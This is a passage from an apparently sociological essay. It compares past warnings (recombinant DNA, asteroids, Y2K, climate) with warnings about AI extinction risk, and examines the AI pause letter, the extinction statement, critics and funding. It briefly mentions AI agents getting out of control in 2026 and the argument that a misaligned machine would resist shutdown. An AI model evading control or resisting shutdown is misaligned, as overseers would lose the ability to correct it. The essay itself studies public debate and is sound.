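In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, making what they called recombinant DNA. The scientists making it were the first to worry about it. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to combine DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, with DNA from a virus that infects bacteria, and then put the hybrid into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. According to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg in June 1971 to object, and Berg postponed the last step.

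A newly isolated enzyme soon made splicing DNA much easier, and in July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. They acknowledged that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the delay would mean losing some worthwhile research. Many colleagues protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone complied.

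About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide whether to resume the experiments they had stopped. They had very little data, and only those experiments could have supplied it. On the second day James Watson, who had signed the letter calling for the pause, demanded an end to it, and the biochemist Maxine Singer asked him what had changed in six months. The scientists agreed to go ahead under graded precautions. Riskier work needed more secure laboratories and "biological containment", which meant using microbes too weak to survive outside. Only four or five people voted against the final statement, including Watson and Stanley Cohen, who had also signed the letter.

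The agreement did not calm the public. Fredrickson describes town meetings, bills in Congress and attempts to have courts ban the research. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, attribute some of the fear to *The Andromeda Strain*, a popular story about a deadly microbe, and to commentators who kept asking "what if". Time's *Doomsday*, subtitled "Tinkering with Life", shows the tone of some of the coverage. Many people also confused the work with redesigning human beings, which writers had imagined since the 1960s. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* quotes a 1975 *New York Times* report that mentioned "armies of obedient slaves".

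In 1977, a scientific meeting at Falmouth dismissed the worry that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* could turn into a dangerous germ, and regulators substantially relaxed the rules from the end of 1978. Paul Berg, who had led the call for a pause in recombinant DNA experiments, wrote in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (2004) that scientists had since done hundreds of millions of experiments without any documented hazard to public health, and he accepted that the colleagues who had seen no risk were right.

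Fredrickson argues that Asilomar should not be judged by the later safety record, because nobody there could have known it. That is fair when judging whether the participants were wrong to pause, but the record is still evidence about forecasting. It shows that some of the world's best biologists could take a danger seriously and then fail to find it. Critics object that the scientists kept the decision to themselves and left biological weapons off the agenda. Berg answered that such uses were still far in the future.

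### Asteroid impacts

In 1980, the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter and two colleagues proposed that an asteroid impact had killed the dinosaurs. Astronomers began to ask when the next large one might come. The geologist Gene Shoemaker led a workshop on the question in Colorado in 1981, according to *Clark Chapman*, Asteroid Day's profile of one of the participants. For years hardly anyone else took the subject seriously. The Dish's *From Amnesia To Armageddon* (2013) quotes Don Yeomans, who ran NASA's programme on near-Earth objects, on "the giggle factor", meaning that people laughed and asked when the last impact had been.

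In the mid-1990s, the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro estimated that impacts from space large enough to disrupt civilisation happen once every few hundred thousand years on average. That implies that the chance of such an impact in the next hundred years is one in a few thousand. The proposed response was Spaceguard, a search that would use six telescopes around the world to find more than 95% of the threatening objects at least a kilometre wide within 30 years, at a cost of $300 million.

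Funding to search for objects that might hit the Earth came slowly until July 1994, when pieces of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 crashed into Jupiter. According to NASA, nobody had ever watched such a collision as it happened. The Planetary Society's *What the Shoemaker-Levy 9 Impact Taught Us* reports that NASA then recommitted itself to the search, and in 1998 the agency set out to find 90% of the kilometre-sized objects within ten years. It reached that target slightly late and found none on course to hit the Earth in the next century.

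Those who warned of asteroid impacts were unusually calm. Chapman, an astronomer who had worked on the problem since 1981, told a congressional committee that people could "still sleep well at night" (*The Threat of Impact by Near-Earth Asteroids*, 1998). People still disagree about how much to spend on smaller objects, such as the one that exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013 and injured more than a thousand people. Scientists have also argued about whether to develop ways of deflecting asteroids before they are needed, because the same methods could push a harmless asteroid towards the Earth.

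### The year 2000 bug

To save memory, early programmers stored years as two digits, so many programs could not tell 2000 from 1900. Engineers knew about the fault for decades. Peter de Jager, who became the best-known person warning about it, said that when he raised it at IBM in 1977, his managers told him to relax because 2000 was 23 years away. He published an article called "Doomsday 2000" in 1993 and testified to the US Congress and the Canadian parliament in 1996. By then people's fears included bank failures, power cuts and accidental missile launches.

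Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars, by the usual estimates, to find and repair programs affected by the Year 2000 bug. Congress passed a law in 1998 to encourage firms to share what they knew about faults and fixes. Russia and the United States worked together to prevent a computer error from being mistaken for a nuclear attack. Canada's armed forces set aside $400 million and prepared more than 10,000 troops to restore services and keep order.

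Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Months later, an English hospital laboratory discovered one of the more serious failures. Its computer had given more than 150 pregnant women wrong estimates of the risk of Down's syndrome.

People still disagree about whether the Y2K repairs prevented a disaster or whether there would have been none anyway. Sceptics note that Italy, Russia and South Korea spent far less and also had few failures. Defenders reply that those countries depended less on old software, bought programs that foreign suppliers had already repaired, and could fix small faults afterwards. The comparison makes it hard to believe that all the spending was necessary, but it does not show that a large bank could have left its systems unrepaired.

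### Global warming in 1988

By the end of the 1970s, most climate scientists expected the planet to warm and thought the effect would probably become evident around 2000. Spencer Weart writes in his history for the American Institute of Physics that groups such as the Sierra Club had known about the problem since the early 1970s but gave it little attention, because they thought they could not mobilise people over something that threatened nobody's "back yard".

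The United States had severe heat and drought in the summer of 1988. That June, the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that warming had begun, and major news organisations covered his warning prominently. Ungar (1992), in *The Rise and (Relative) Decline of Global Warming as a Social Problem*, argues that the weather created what he calls a social scare, which won scientists the attention they had failed to get before. In his account, claims about the environment or nuclear danger do best when they "piggyback on dramatic real-world events".

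Governments responded by setting up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 1988 and agreeing a climate treaty in 1992. By the time of that treaty, Ungar was already reporting that demands for action had weakened and attention had moved to other issues. A summary in the Oxford Research Encyclopedia of Climate Science gives a simpler explanation, that public concern and government action rise and fall with the amount of news coverage. Organised opposition also grew. *Challenging Global Warming as a Social Problem* (McCright and Dunlap, 2000) analysed the counter-claims of the American conservative movement. Opponents typically argued that the evidence was weak, that warming might do some good, or that the proposed remedies would cost more than they saved.

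Temperatures kept rising whether or not people were paying attention, and the harm has now begun. Scientists still disagree about how severe it will become, and politicians about how much to spend on limiting it. The basic forecast was right, but the 1988 drought, which persuaded the public, was poor evidence for it. Climatologists soon traced much of the drought to unusual sea temperatures in the tropical Pacific.

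### What changes when the harm lies ahead

A warning is easy to ignore when no one has been harmed yet. In The Christian Science Monitor's *When asteroids get too close for comfort*, the researcher Daniel Durda says people know that an impact will come, "but not tomorrow", which lets them put off thinking about it. People who give such warnings therefore look for something to cite in place of victims. Astronomers could cite the extinction of the dinosaurs, and biologists could cite SV40, a virus that had contaminated polio vaccine given to millions of people, though by 1973 experts could find no sign that it had changed cancer rates. The year 2000 computer bug had already caused some harm by 1997, when a grocer in Michigan sued over cash registers that crashed when customers used cards expiring in 2000. Farmers who lost crops in 1988 looked like victims of global warming, even though the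 connection was doubtful.

Amplification also happened in a different order than at Three Mile Island. The warning came first, and sometimes years passed before an event drew public attention to it, even if the event was not an example of the danger. A comet hitting Jupiter harmed nobody and barely changed astronomers' estimate of the risk to the Earth, but it changed what politicians were willing to fund. So the timing of public concern can depend more on luck than on any change in the danger. The DNA scientists needed no such event, because their own decision to stop work was startling enough to draw attention. The year 2000 bug had a fixed date, so reporters had a reason to return to it as the deadline approached.

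People also have to rely on experts and scenarios instead of experience. Few people outside laboratories could judge what a hybrid virus might do, and many filled the gap with stories they already knew. At Asilomar, scientists kept imagining new ways for things to go wrong, but they couldn't say which ones deserved a precaution either. The Y2K bug was the exception. Engineers could set a test machine's clock to the last minute of 1999 and watch what happened, which made the warnings credible to managers who had no interest in talk of doomsday. AI falls in between. Developers can test the systems they have, and people saw AI agents get out of control in several incidents in 2026, but nobody can test future systems.

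With no deaths to count, the people giving these warnings usually relied on expert judgement, sometimes with a number attached. Only the astronomers had a good estimate of probability, because they could use craters and surveys of the sky to work out how often large objects strike. At Asilomar, the scientists sorted experiments into levels of hazard without knowing how likely an accident was at any level. Programmers could count faulty lines of code, but not the chance that thousands of small failures would combine into a large one. Climate scientists gave ranges for future temperatures, which were more informative about the size of the warming than about the odds of a disaster.

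Many forecasts are also hard to test by waiting. If a civilisation-disrupting impact comes once every 300,000 years on average, a century without one has a probability of about 99.97%, so a quiet century is almost no evidence about the risk. One cool year would not have refuted global warming either. But predictions about the year 2000 computer bug had a deadline, and an uneventful January refuted the worst of them within weeks. Predictions about recombinant DNA had no deadline, yet quiet years were still evidence against the danger because each included so many experiments. After *n* trials with no accident, statisticians can rule out, with 95% confidence, an accident rate above roughly 3/*n*. A hundred million safe experiments would therefore put the rate below about one in 33 million. That limit applies only to experiments like the ones people have done, not to a deliberate attempt to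 make a dangerous virus.

The last difficulty is that successful prevention removes the evidence that it was needed, a problem often called the prevention paradox or preparedness paradox. The year 2000 bug is the standard example. January 2000 would have been quiet whether the repairs worked or the danger was never serious, so the uneventful outcome doesn't prove either explanation. The paradox also gives people who issue warnings an excuse, since they can credit every failed prediction to their own efforts.

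There are ways to tell whether precautions prevented a disaster or were never needed. One is to compare places that took precautions with places that did not, as critics of the year 2000 spending did. Another is to remove the precautions gradually and see whether harm appears, as regulators in effect did with recombinant DNA. Some historians think commercial pressure loosened those rules at least as much as evidence did, but no disaster followed, which suggests that the strict rules had not been preventing one. If a spacecraft deflected an asteroid, astronomers could calculate where the asteroid would otherwise have gone. Nobody has yet prevented global warming, so predictions of it can be checked against what has happened.

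### Are these extinction panics?

Tyler Austin Harper, who studies the history of Western fears about human extinction, places concern about AI in a longer series of such fears. In *The 100-Year Extinction Panic Is Back, Right on Schedule* (2024), he argues that they spike in short, intense "extinction panics" when science, technology or politics changes quickly, then subside as people get used to the change. His main example is the 1920s, after a world war and a pandemic.

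In his 1924 essay "Shall We All Commit Suicide?", Winston Churchill said that humanity now had the tools to exterminate itself. The novelist H. G. Wells and the biologist J. B. S. Haldane wrote similar warnings. Some of the fears were about machines. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), artificial workers wipe out humanity. The play so disturbed Makoto Nishimura, a Japanese biology professor, that he set out to build friendly robots as an alternative. Harper calls these "elite panics", meaning panics that prominent people create and spread because they fear losing their position as society changes.

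Harper says that some past panics rested on bad science while others, such as those about nuclear war, rested on real threats, and he wants governments to take AI seriously. He objects to fatalism because people who believe humanity is too selfish or violent to save itself have little reason to try, and he suggests that this belief may help bring about disaster. He cites the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned chemical and biological weapons in war, as proof that people can act on a fear. Armies did not use chemical weapons on European battlefields in the Second World War, although fear of retaliation may explain that as well as the treaty does.

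His evidence shows that famous people wrote about extinction in the 1920s. It is weaker on how widely the public shared their fear, since there were no opinion polls to measure it. The writers he quotes are also awkward examples for a sceptic to use. They were wrong to the extent that they expected extinction soon, but they were right that a far more dangerous kind of weapon was coming. Churchill imagined a bomb the size of an orange that could destroy a town, and Haldane wrote about the destructive power inside the atom. Twenty years later, atomic bombs destroyed two cities.

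Only survivors can look back on fears of extinction, so they will always find that those fears were false, whether the danger had been large or small. Harper takes comfort in the fact that humanity is still here even though nearly every generation has thought it would be the last, but this selection effect makes that fact less reassuring.

### The argument from past false alarms

In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, James Lewis calls alarm about AI the latest in a series of panics, "all of which have proven to be wrong". His examples include a 1964 magazine article announcing an age of famine, claims in the 1970s that the Earth could not support 4 billion people, and a 2019 prediction that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions of people in a short time. He notes that the population is now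 8 billion and that COVID-19 killed 7 million people in three years.

The pandemic is a surprising choice, since a forecast that came within a factor of two or so, before anyone had heard of the virus, is hardly a false alarm. Seven million is roughly the number of deaths that countries reported, and the World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths for 2020 and 2021 alone. Lewis's series also appears to contain only false alarms partly because he leaves out nuclear war, which he accepts as a real existential threat.

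A list of false alarms is not enough to calculate a base rate, the share of all comparable warnings that came true. A researcher would have to decide in advance which warnings count, collect the correct ones as well as the mistaken ones, and choose how to classify dangers that people averted. Correct warnings are easy to find. In 1974, two chemists warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer, and in 1985 British scientists reported a hole in it over Antarctica.

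Even a complete list of earlier warnings would be limited evidence. If ten comparable, independent warnings of extinction each had a 26% chance of coming true, all ten would still prove false about 5% of the time. Ruling out a 1% chance with the same confidence would take about 300 false warnings in a row, and nobody has a list anywhere near that long.

The lesson of earlier predictions also depends on which cases are comparable to AI. People who dismiss AI risk often mention trains and electricity, but there is little sign that experts expected either to end the world. Victorian doctors suggested that rail travel could drive passengers mad, and New Yorkers objected to overhead wires after several people died of electric shocks. In 2008, some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, but physicists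 overwhelmingly rejected the idea. Neither kind of case is a close match for AI, because experts are divided over its risks.

The argument has some force. Confident experts have predicted disasters that never came, and in the case of recombinant DNA they had excellent credentials and no obvious ulterior motive. An expert's alarm is therefore a reason to look for evidence, but it cannot replace that evidence. Past mistakes also don't show that the present warning is mistaken.

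### The four cases beside AI

How much weight a warning deserves depends partly on whether the people giving it also build the hazard. Berg thought the public trusted the DNA scientists because they called attention to the risks of their own research even though they had every reason to want it left alone. They also stopped the experiments they were worried about, which made their sincerity easier to believe. The company leaders who signed the extinction statement in 2023, however, went on building more powerful systems. People who gave other warnings usually had something to gain too. Astronomers wanted telescopes, and some of those who warned about the year 2000 bug sold repairs.

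Whether people could recover from a mistake also matters. Berg and Singer recommend rules that start strict and loosen as knowledge grows. This approach suits a hazard whose early failures are small enough to learn from, but it offers little protection if the first serious failure is permanent.

| Case | Base rate | Visible precursors | Reversibility | Do the warners build the hazard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
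| Recombinant DNA | None in 1974; a long record without documented harm since | Hybrid viruses and contaminated vaccine, with no known harm to people | Scientists could stop an experiment but might not be able to recall an escaped microbe | Yes |
| Asteroid impact | One civilisation-disrupting impact every few hundred thousand years | Craters, an explosion over Siberia in 1908 and the Jupiter collision of 1994 | Deflection may be possible with years of notice; the damage from a large impact would last | No |
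| Year 2000 bug | None for a worldwide failure, though engineers could count faulty programs | Crashed cash registers and failed tests | High, since engineers could repair most systems after a failure | Partly; programmers created the fault and some warners sold repairs |
| Global warming, as of 1988 | None for warming caused by people, though past climates offered a guide | Rising temperatures; the 1988 drought was weak evidence | Low, because carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries | Only as ordinary users of fossil fuels |
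| Catastrophic AI risk | None | The agent incidents of 2026, whose bearing on a catastrophe people dispute | Developers can withdraw a system while they still control it; extinction would be permanent | Some do, including company leaders; many academics and campaigners do not |

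## Who makes the claims: documents, interviews and funding records

Four overlapping groups turned AI catastrophe into a public issue: famous people from outside the field, a research community that philanthropists largely funded, leading AI scientists, and the heads of AI companies. Most of the evidence about them comes from press archives, tweets, online forums, interviews with people who signed open letters, and funding records.

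### Famous commentators, 2014 to 2018

In May 2014, just after the film *Transcendence* came out, the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell published a warning in the British newspaper *The Independent*. Dismissing intelligent machines as science fiction, they wrote, might be "our worst mistake in history", according to a University of Nottingham blog. By December, Nick Bostrom's new book and remarks by Hawking and Elon Musk had "the media buzzing", according to the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014).

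In *Exploring expanding expertise*, Galanos (2019) followed such statements through the press from 2014 to 2018 and looked for their influence in policy documents from the European Union, Britain and the United States. Galanos calls the speakers "expanding experts", people whose standing in one field wins them an audience in another, and concluded that they influenced government documents and that people who knew AI well were largely absent from the debate.

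This kind of study can show that officials took up a famous person's worry, but they did not always agree with it. A White House report of October 2016, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, discussed machines beyond human control and concluded that the idea should have little effect on current policy. Some AI specialists were involved too. Russell co-wrote the field's standard textbook, and in January 2015 Demis Hassabis, Yann LeCun and many other AI researchers signed a Future of Life Institute letter calling for research on keeping AI safe and beneficial.

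Neri and Cozman (2020), in *The role of experts in the public perception of risk*, applied the social amplification framework to Twitter posts from 2007 to 2018. They found that people mostly associated AI risk with existential risk, and that this became common after the fourth quarter of 2014, when Musk and Hawking made their best-known remarks. They attribute the change to public statements by experts, because no actual disaster had prompted it. Some of these experts are probably the same people whose knowledge of AI Galanos questions. Twitter users do not represent the general public, so the study is better evidence of when the online conversation changed than of what most people believed.

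By 2023, leading AI researchers were also warning about extinction, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun for work on neural networks. In a later talk, Galanos connects the dispute among specialists to an older rivalry between researchers who built AI from explicit rules and symbols and those who used neural networks. The symbolic researchers had seen funding collapse after earlier hype, and they often criticised talk of existential risk. Neural-network researchers had once avoided the label "AI", but took it back when their methods succeeded. The rivalry explains only some of the disagreement, since LeCun, a neural-network pioneer, is among the best-known sceptics.

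### A research community with its own institutions

Much of the detailed argument behind the warnings came from a smaller community. Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) argue in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* that this community formed when several overlapping groups merged. Its members draw on longtermism, existential risk studies and effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with limited time and money. Ahmed and colleagues call it an "epistemic community", meaning people who share values and methods of producing knowledge.

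Ahmed and colleagues examined four of the community's activities: online forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers on safety, and prize competitions. In their introduction, they imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, debates AI on forums and then takes a job building large language models. In the evenings, the student reads safety papers that other members post on the forums. They conclude that recruiting people and producing research reinforce each other, and that members who move into companies, universities and policy organisations keep giving the community a voice there.

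Such close ties make the members' agreement weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of unconnected people. But most academic fields also have their own conferences, prizes and standard reading, and the study doesn't compare this group with them or measure how many members reached their views independently.

Some people inside the community share the worry. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 AI safety researchers between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer asked them to answer from their own view of the world and avoid deferring to others. When asked about the community's mistakes, some named insularity and too little independent thought. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that researchers who built their own institutions escaped some of academia's faults but perhaps lost some of its strengths.

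### Unstated assumptions in the academic papers

Bareis and colleagues looked at the peer-reviewed part of this literature. In September 2024, they searched two large databases, Scopus and Web of Science, and found 233 entries, or 188 without duplicates. They kept 110 after reading the abstracts and 81 after reading the papers, with at least two of the three reviewers reading each one.

Bareis and colleagues found that many papers rely on undefended assumptions. One is that beating people at games and on standard tests shows that a machine is approaching general intelligence. Another is that consciousness will emerge once the software performs well enough, which philosophers and neuroscientists have disputed for decades. Many papers also treat the future as calculable. One speculates that AI agents built on language models could lower the chance of catastrophe to about 0.05%, and another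 gives a 5% chance that AI with general, human-level ability will arrive within a few years. Bareis and colleagues think such figures make guesses look like measurements.

Physical and economic limits were the most common omission. Almost no paper considered whether there would be enough chips, data centres or investment for AI to keep improving. The philosopher David Thorstad was an exception, arguing that growth in computing hardware was slowing and research was becoming less productive.

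The missing assumptions matter most for forecasts of when dangerous AI will arrive. They matter less for the argument that a capable machine with the wrong goal would resist being switched off, which doesn't depend on the price of chips. The review also excludes blogs, most books and technical reports, where the community has published much of its most influential work. The reviewers acknowledge that critical views seem to appear outside these databases too. The review therefore shows that the indexed literature is weak, but the best arguments on either side may be elsewhere.

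### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute published its open letter on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model. The letter's main demand was that all AI laboratories immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable, and that governments should impose one if the laboratories would not. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety rules for independent auditors to check.

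The letter also called for regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of large amounts of computing power, ways to label AI-made content, legal liability for harm and public money for safety research. It did not call for a halt to AI use or to most AI research.

Bengio, Russell, Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari signed the letter. Some early signatures were fake, including LeCun's. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) reports that the letter had more than 50,000 signatures within two months, though the institute's own page lists about 33,000.

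"Pause Giant AI Experiments" asks whether we should risk losing control of civilisation but does not describe how that might happen. It also does not define "more powerful than GPT-4" or explain how anyone would check that a company had stopped training such systems. The letter mentions propaganda and lost jobs but not discrimination or surveillance. In April 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and added that his company was not then training GPT-5.

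No leading company announced a six-month pause. Musk had registered a new AI company, xAI, two weeks before the letter appeared.

### What the signatories believed

Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two MIT students, emailed signatories to find out why they had signed. They wrote to the first hundred whose addresses they could find, along with nearly every early signatory from MIT. Of the 143 people they contacted, 37 replied and 21 gave interviews. They wrote the paper for a course, without peer review, but the interviewees reviewed and approved how it represented them.

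Almost nobody in the sample had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", and another, Ricardo Baeza-Yates, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. A large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes described in parts of the letter. They signed because they thought development was moving too fast and wanted companies, regulators and the public to notice.

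Some signatories also hoped the letter would help the companies. Phillip Isola, an MIT professor who had worked at OpenAI, blamed competition for the speed of development, and the neuroethicist Peter Reiner thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. The signatories worried about misinformation, emotional attachment to chatbots, job losses and the concentration of power. Only a few mentioned the environment. One who did fear extinction, James Koppel, argued that even a 1% chance would be reason enough not to build powerful AI.

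Only 37 people replied, many from one university, so their answers can't be used to estimate what share of all the signatories expected a catastrophe. But the interviews show that people signed for very different reasons, and that fewer people agreed with the letter's most alarming lines than signed it. News reports that treated every signatory as a believer in AI doom were wrong about at least some of them.

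### The extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published the extinction statement on 30 May 2023. It was only one sentence long, which made it harder for readers to accept one part and reject another.

More than 350 people had signed the statement when it appeared, including Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The law professor Ryan Calo noted in Undark that the signatories also included a sitting member of Congress, a former state supreme court justice and hundreds of people listed as "AI Scientists".

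The heads of those three companies had not signed the pause letter, whose proposed pause would have stopped their most important work. The extinction statement required nothing of them and left out who was creating the risk, so a company could sign without admitting responsibility.

Critics often discuss the two texts as if they were one. *Measuring the Machine* (2026), for example, calls both "the Pause letters". It reports that Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, complained that some of the main signatories had the power to pause AI themselves. Her complaint fits the company heads who signed the extinction statement, but most signatories of the actual pause letter did not run AI companies. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson called the extinction statement "openly regulatory interference", and others accused signatories of trying to shut out competitors.

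### The counter-claimants

Some critics accept that AI is dangerous but think the warnings are about the wrong dangers. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argued in *Scientific American* in August 2023 that wrongful arrests, surveillance and deepfake pornography needed more attention than imagined extinction. They also urged policymakers to rely on solid research instead of papers from AI companies. Bender had a particular reason to object to the pause letter, because its first footnote cited her paper with Timnit Gebru and two others on the dangers of language models. The four replied that the harms came from people and companies using these systems now, not from imaginary powerful minds.

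This position has strong evidence behind it, since the harms it describes have identifiable victims, but it does not show that the forecast is false. A government could accept everything Bender and Hanna say about surveillance and still need to know whether a future system might escape control.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raised a different objection in their March 2023 reply to the pause letter, which they said replaced real risks with speculative versions of them. For example, the letter warned of floods of deliberate disinformation, while they were more worried about people relying on inaccurate tools. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society greatly but over decades.

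Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it and getting organisations to use them. They argue that even if invention speeds up, hospitals, courts and power companies will adopt AI slowly because mistakes there can do serious harm, and that this gives people time to learn and correct problems. They favour making society more resilient over restricting who may build powerful AI, which they think would concentrate power and make society more fragile. Their case depends heavily on slow adoption, because people would have much less time to correct problems if organisations began handing AI control of important systems within a few years.

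Other critics doubt that distant forecasts can guide policy. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* accepts that people could cause mass death by misusing AI, but argues that planning becomes less practical the further ahead one looks. The Living Library collects blunter dismissals from 2023. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called the fears "preposterously ridiculous", and Aidan Gomez, the head of the AI company Cohere, called them "an absurd use of our time". Whittaker said there was no more evidence of existential risk than in 1950.

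Another group treats the alarm itself as the problem. In *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) document what they consider extreme rhetoric about AI. Two of them worked for the R Street Institute and the Abundance Institute, which generally favour lighter regulation of technology. They define a technopanic as an intense public, political and academic response to a technology. Unlike the sociologists' definition of a moral panic, theirs does not require the response to exceed the danger, so calling an alarm a technopanic does not show that it is exaggerated.

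### Who pays for the warnings

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of work on catastrophic AI risk. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its grant records include $30 million for OpenAI in 2017 and $55 million in 2019 to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. In 2022, it gave about $5.2 million to the Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement the following year.

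Another funder was Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Ahmed and colleagues say that money from his foundation's Future Fund helped bring longtermist ideas into the mainstream in 2022, before FTX went bankrupt and the fund dissolved. Bloomberg reported in 2023 that FTX's bankruptcy administrators were investigating $6.5 million that the company had paid to the Center for AI Safety.

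Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research in 2015. In 2021, Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave the institute cryptocurrency then worth about $665 million, according to Politico.

Some of the money pays for people to work in government and the press. Politico reported in October 2023 that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, with funding from Open Philanthropy, was placing technology fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Horizon denied pushing a particular agenda. Open Philanthropy has also funded the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which pays for journalists to cover AI in newsrooms. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute began funding people who make online videos and other media about AI risk.

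Some of these funders had a financial interest in AI. Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of both Skype and the Future of Life Institute, were early investors in Anthropic, and FTX put $500 million into the company. A donor with a stake in Anthropic might gain from rules that favor the company but lose if governments slowed the whole industry.

Grants can increase the number of people who study and talk about a danger, and researchers who depend on one funder have a reason not to annoy it. Funding records don't show whether anyone changed their mind for money, because a funder who fears AI will choose applicants who already fear it. There is some evidence that Open Philanthropy tolerated disagreement. In 2023, it ran an essay contest for arguments that might change its views. One of the two top prizes went to an argument that financial markets did not expect transformative AI within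 30 years, and the other went to a critique of a popular argument that humans would suddenly lose control of AI.

### Who pays for the counter-claims

Researchers who put present harms first also rely on foundations. In 2021, Gebru launched the Distributed AI Research Institute, where Hanna works, with $3.7 million from the Ford and MacArthur foundations and others. In November 2023, ten foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI in the public interest. In October 2025, a partly overlapping group promised $500 million over five years. These grants cover subjects such as jobs, education and democracy, so only part of the money supports claims that compete with warnings about extinction.

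The industry spends its money more directly on politics. In August 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI president Greg Brockman helped launch Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes separate state AI laws and wants a single national framework. The committee said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year. A sister organisation, Build American AI, announced a $10 million advertising campaign. Meta created its own committees, and *The New York Times* reported in February 2026 that the company was putting $65 million into state elections.

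Not all of this money pays for arguments about AI. Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored a safety law for advanced AI. One early advertisement attacked him over his former employer's work for the immigration authorities. A committee can weaken support for regulation without persuading anyone that AI is safe. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards, so money from the AI industry was funding both sides in the same elections.

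Money may also influence what scientists publish. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), the researchers Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf argue that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what can appear in mainstream computer science. If so, this influence could encourage or discourage warnings about AI, because some of those industrialists issue such warnings and others ridicule them.

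### Do companies warn for their own benefit?

The best-known suspicion about the company heads is that they talk about extinction because it is good for business. Kayser-Bril (2026) compares the AI industry with the tobacco industry in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch. He argues that AI companies draw attention to future catastrophes so that politicians neglect discrimination and deepfakes, much as cigarette companies answered evidence of harm by asking for more research. He notes that the nuclear industry, by contrast, always played down the risk of a disaster.

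Kayser-Bril cites a precedent, saying that Musk promoted the hyperloop, a proposed system of passenger capsules, to derail plans for a high-speed railway in California. He also points out that executives who called for a pause in 2023 did not pause. But he offers no document showing that companies planned the strategy, and he wrongly attributes the extinction statement to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, who signed it but did not publish it.

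Calo, in Undark, thinks most of the signatories are sincere, but he suggests two ways their warnings could still benefit companies financially. Worrying about a distant threat costs a company less than fixing biased products or cutting energy use, and talk of extinction advertises its product. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, sees opportunism in the warnings, though he notes that AI researchers have made bold predictions since the field began.

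Companies are accused of three different motives: wanting licences that keep out smaller rivals, wanting to avoid rules about present harms, and wanting publicity. Lobbying records can help test the first two.

In May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate committee that the government should license the most capable AI systems. Critics saw an attempt to protect OpenAI from competitors, although he also said the rules should spare small companies. Two years later, he told senators that requiring government approval before the release of powerful AI would be "disastrous". A company that wanted licensing to protect it from competitors would have had little reason to change its position while it was ahead.

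The record fits the second accusation better. *Time* reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied European officials not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, a classification that would have brought strict duties. At about the same time, Altman said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply, though he soon withdrew the threat. The final Act still imposed extra duties on the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models because of the large-scale risks those models might pose. If companies hoped that talk of catastrophe would spare them regulation, it partly backfired.

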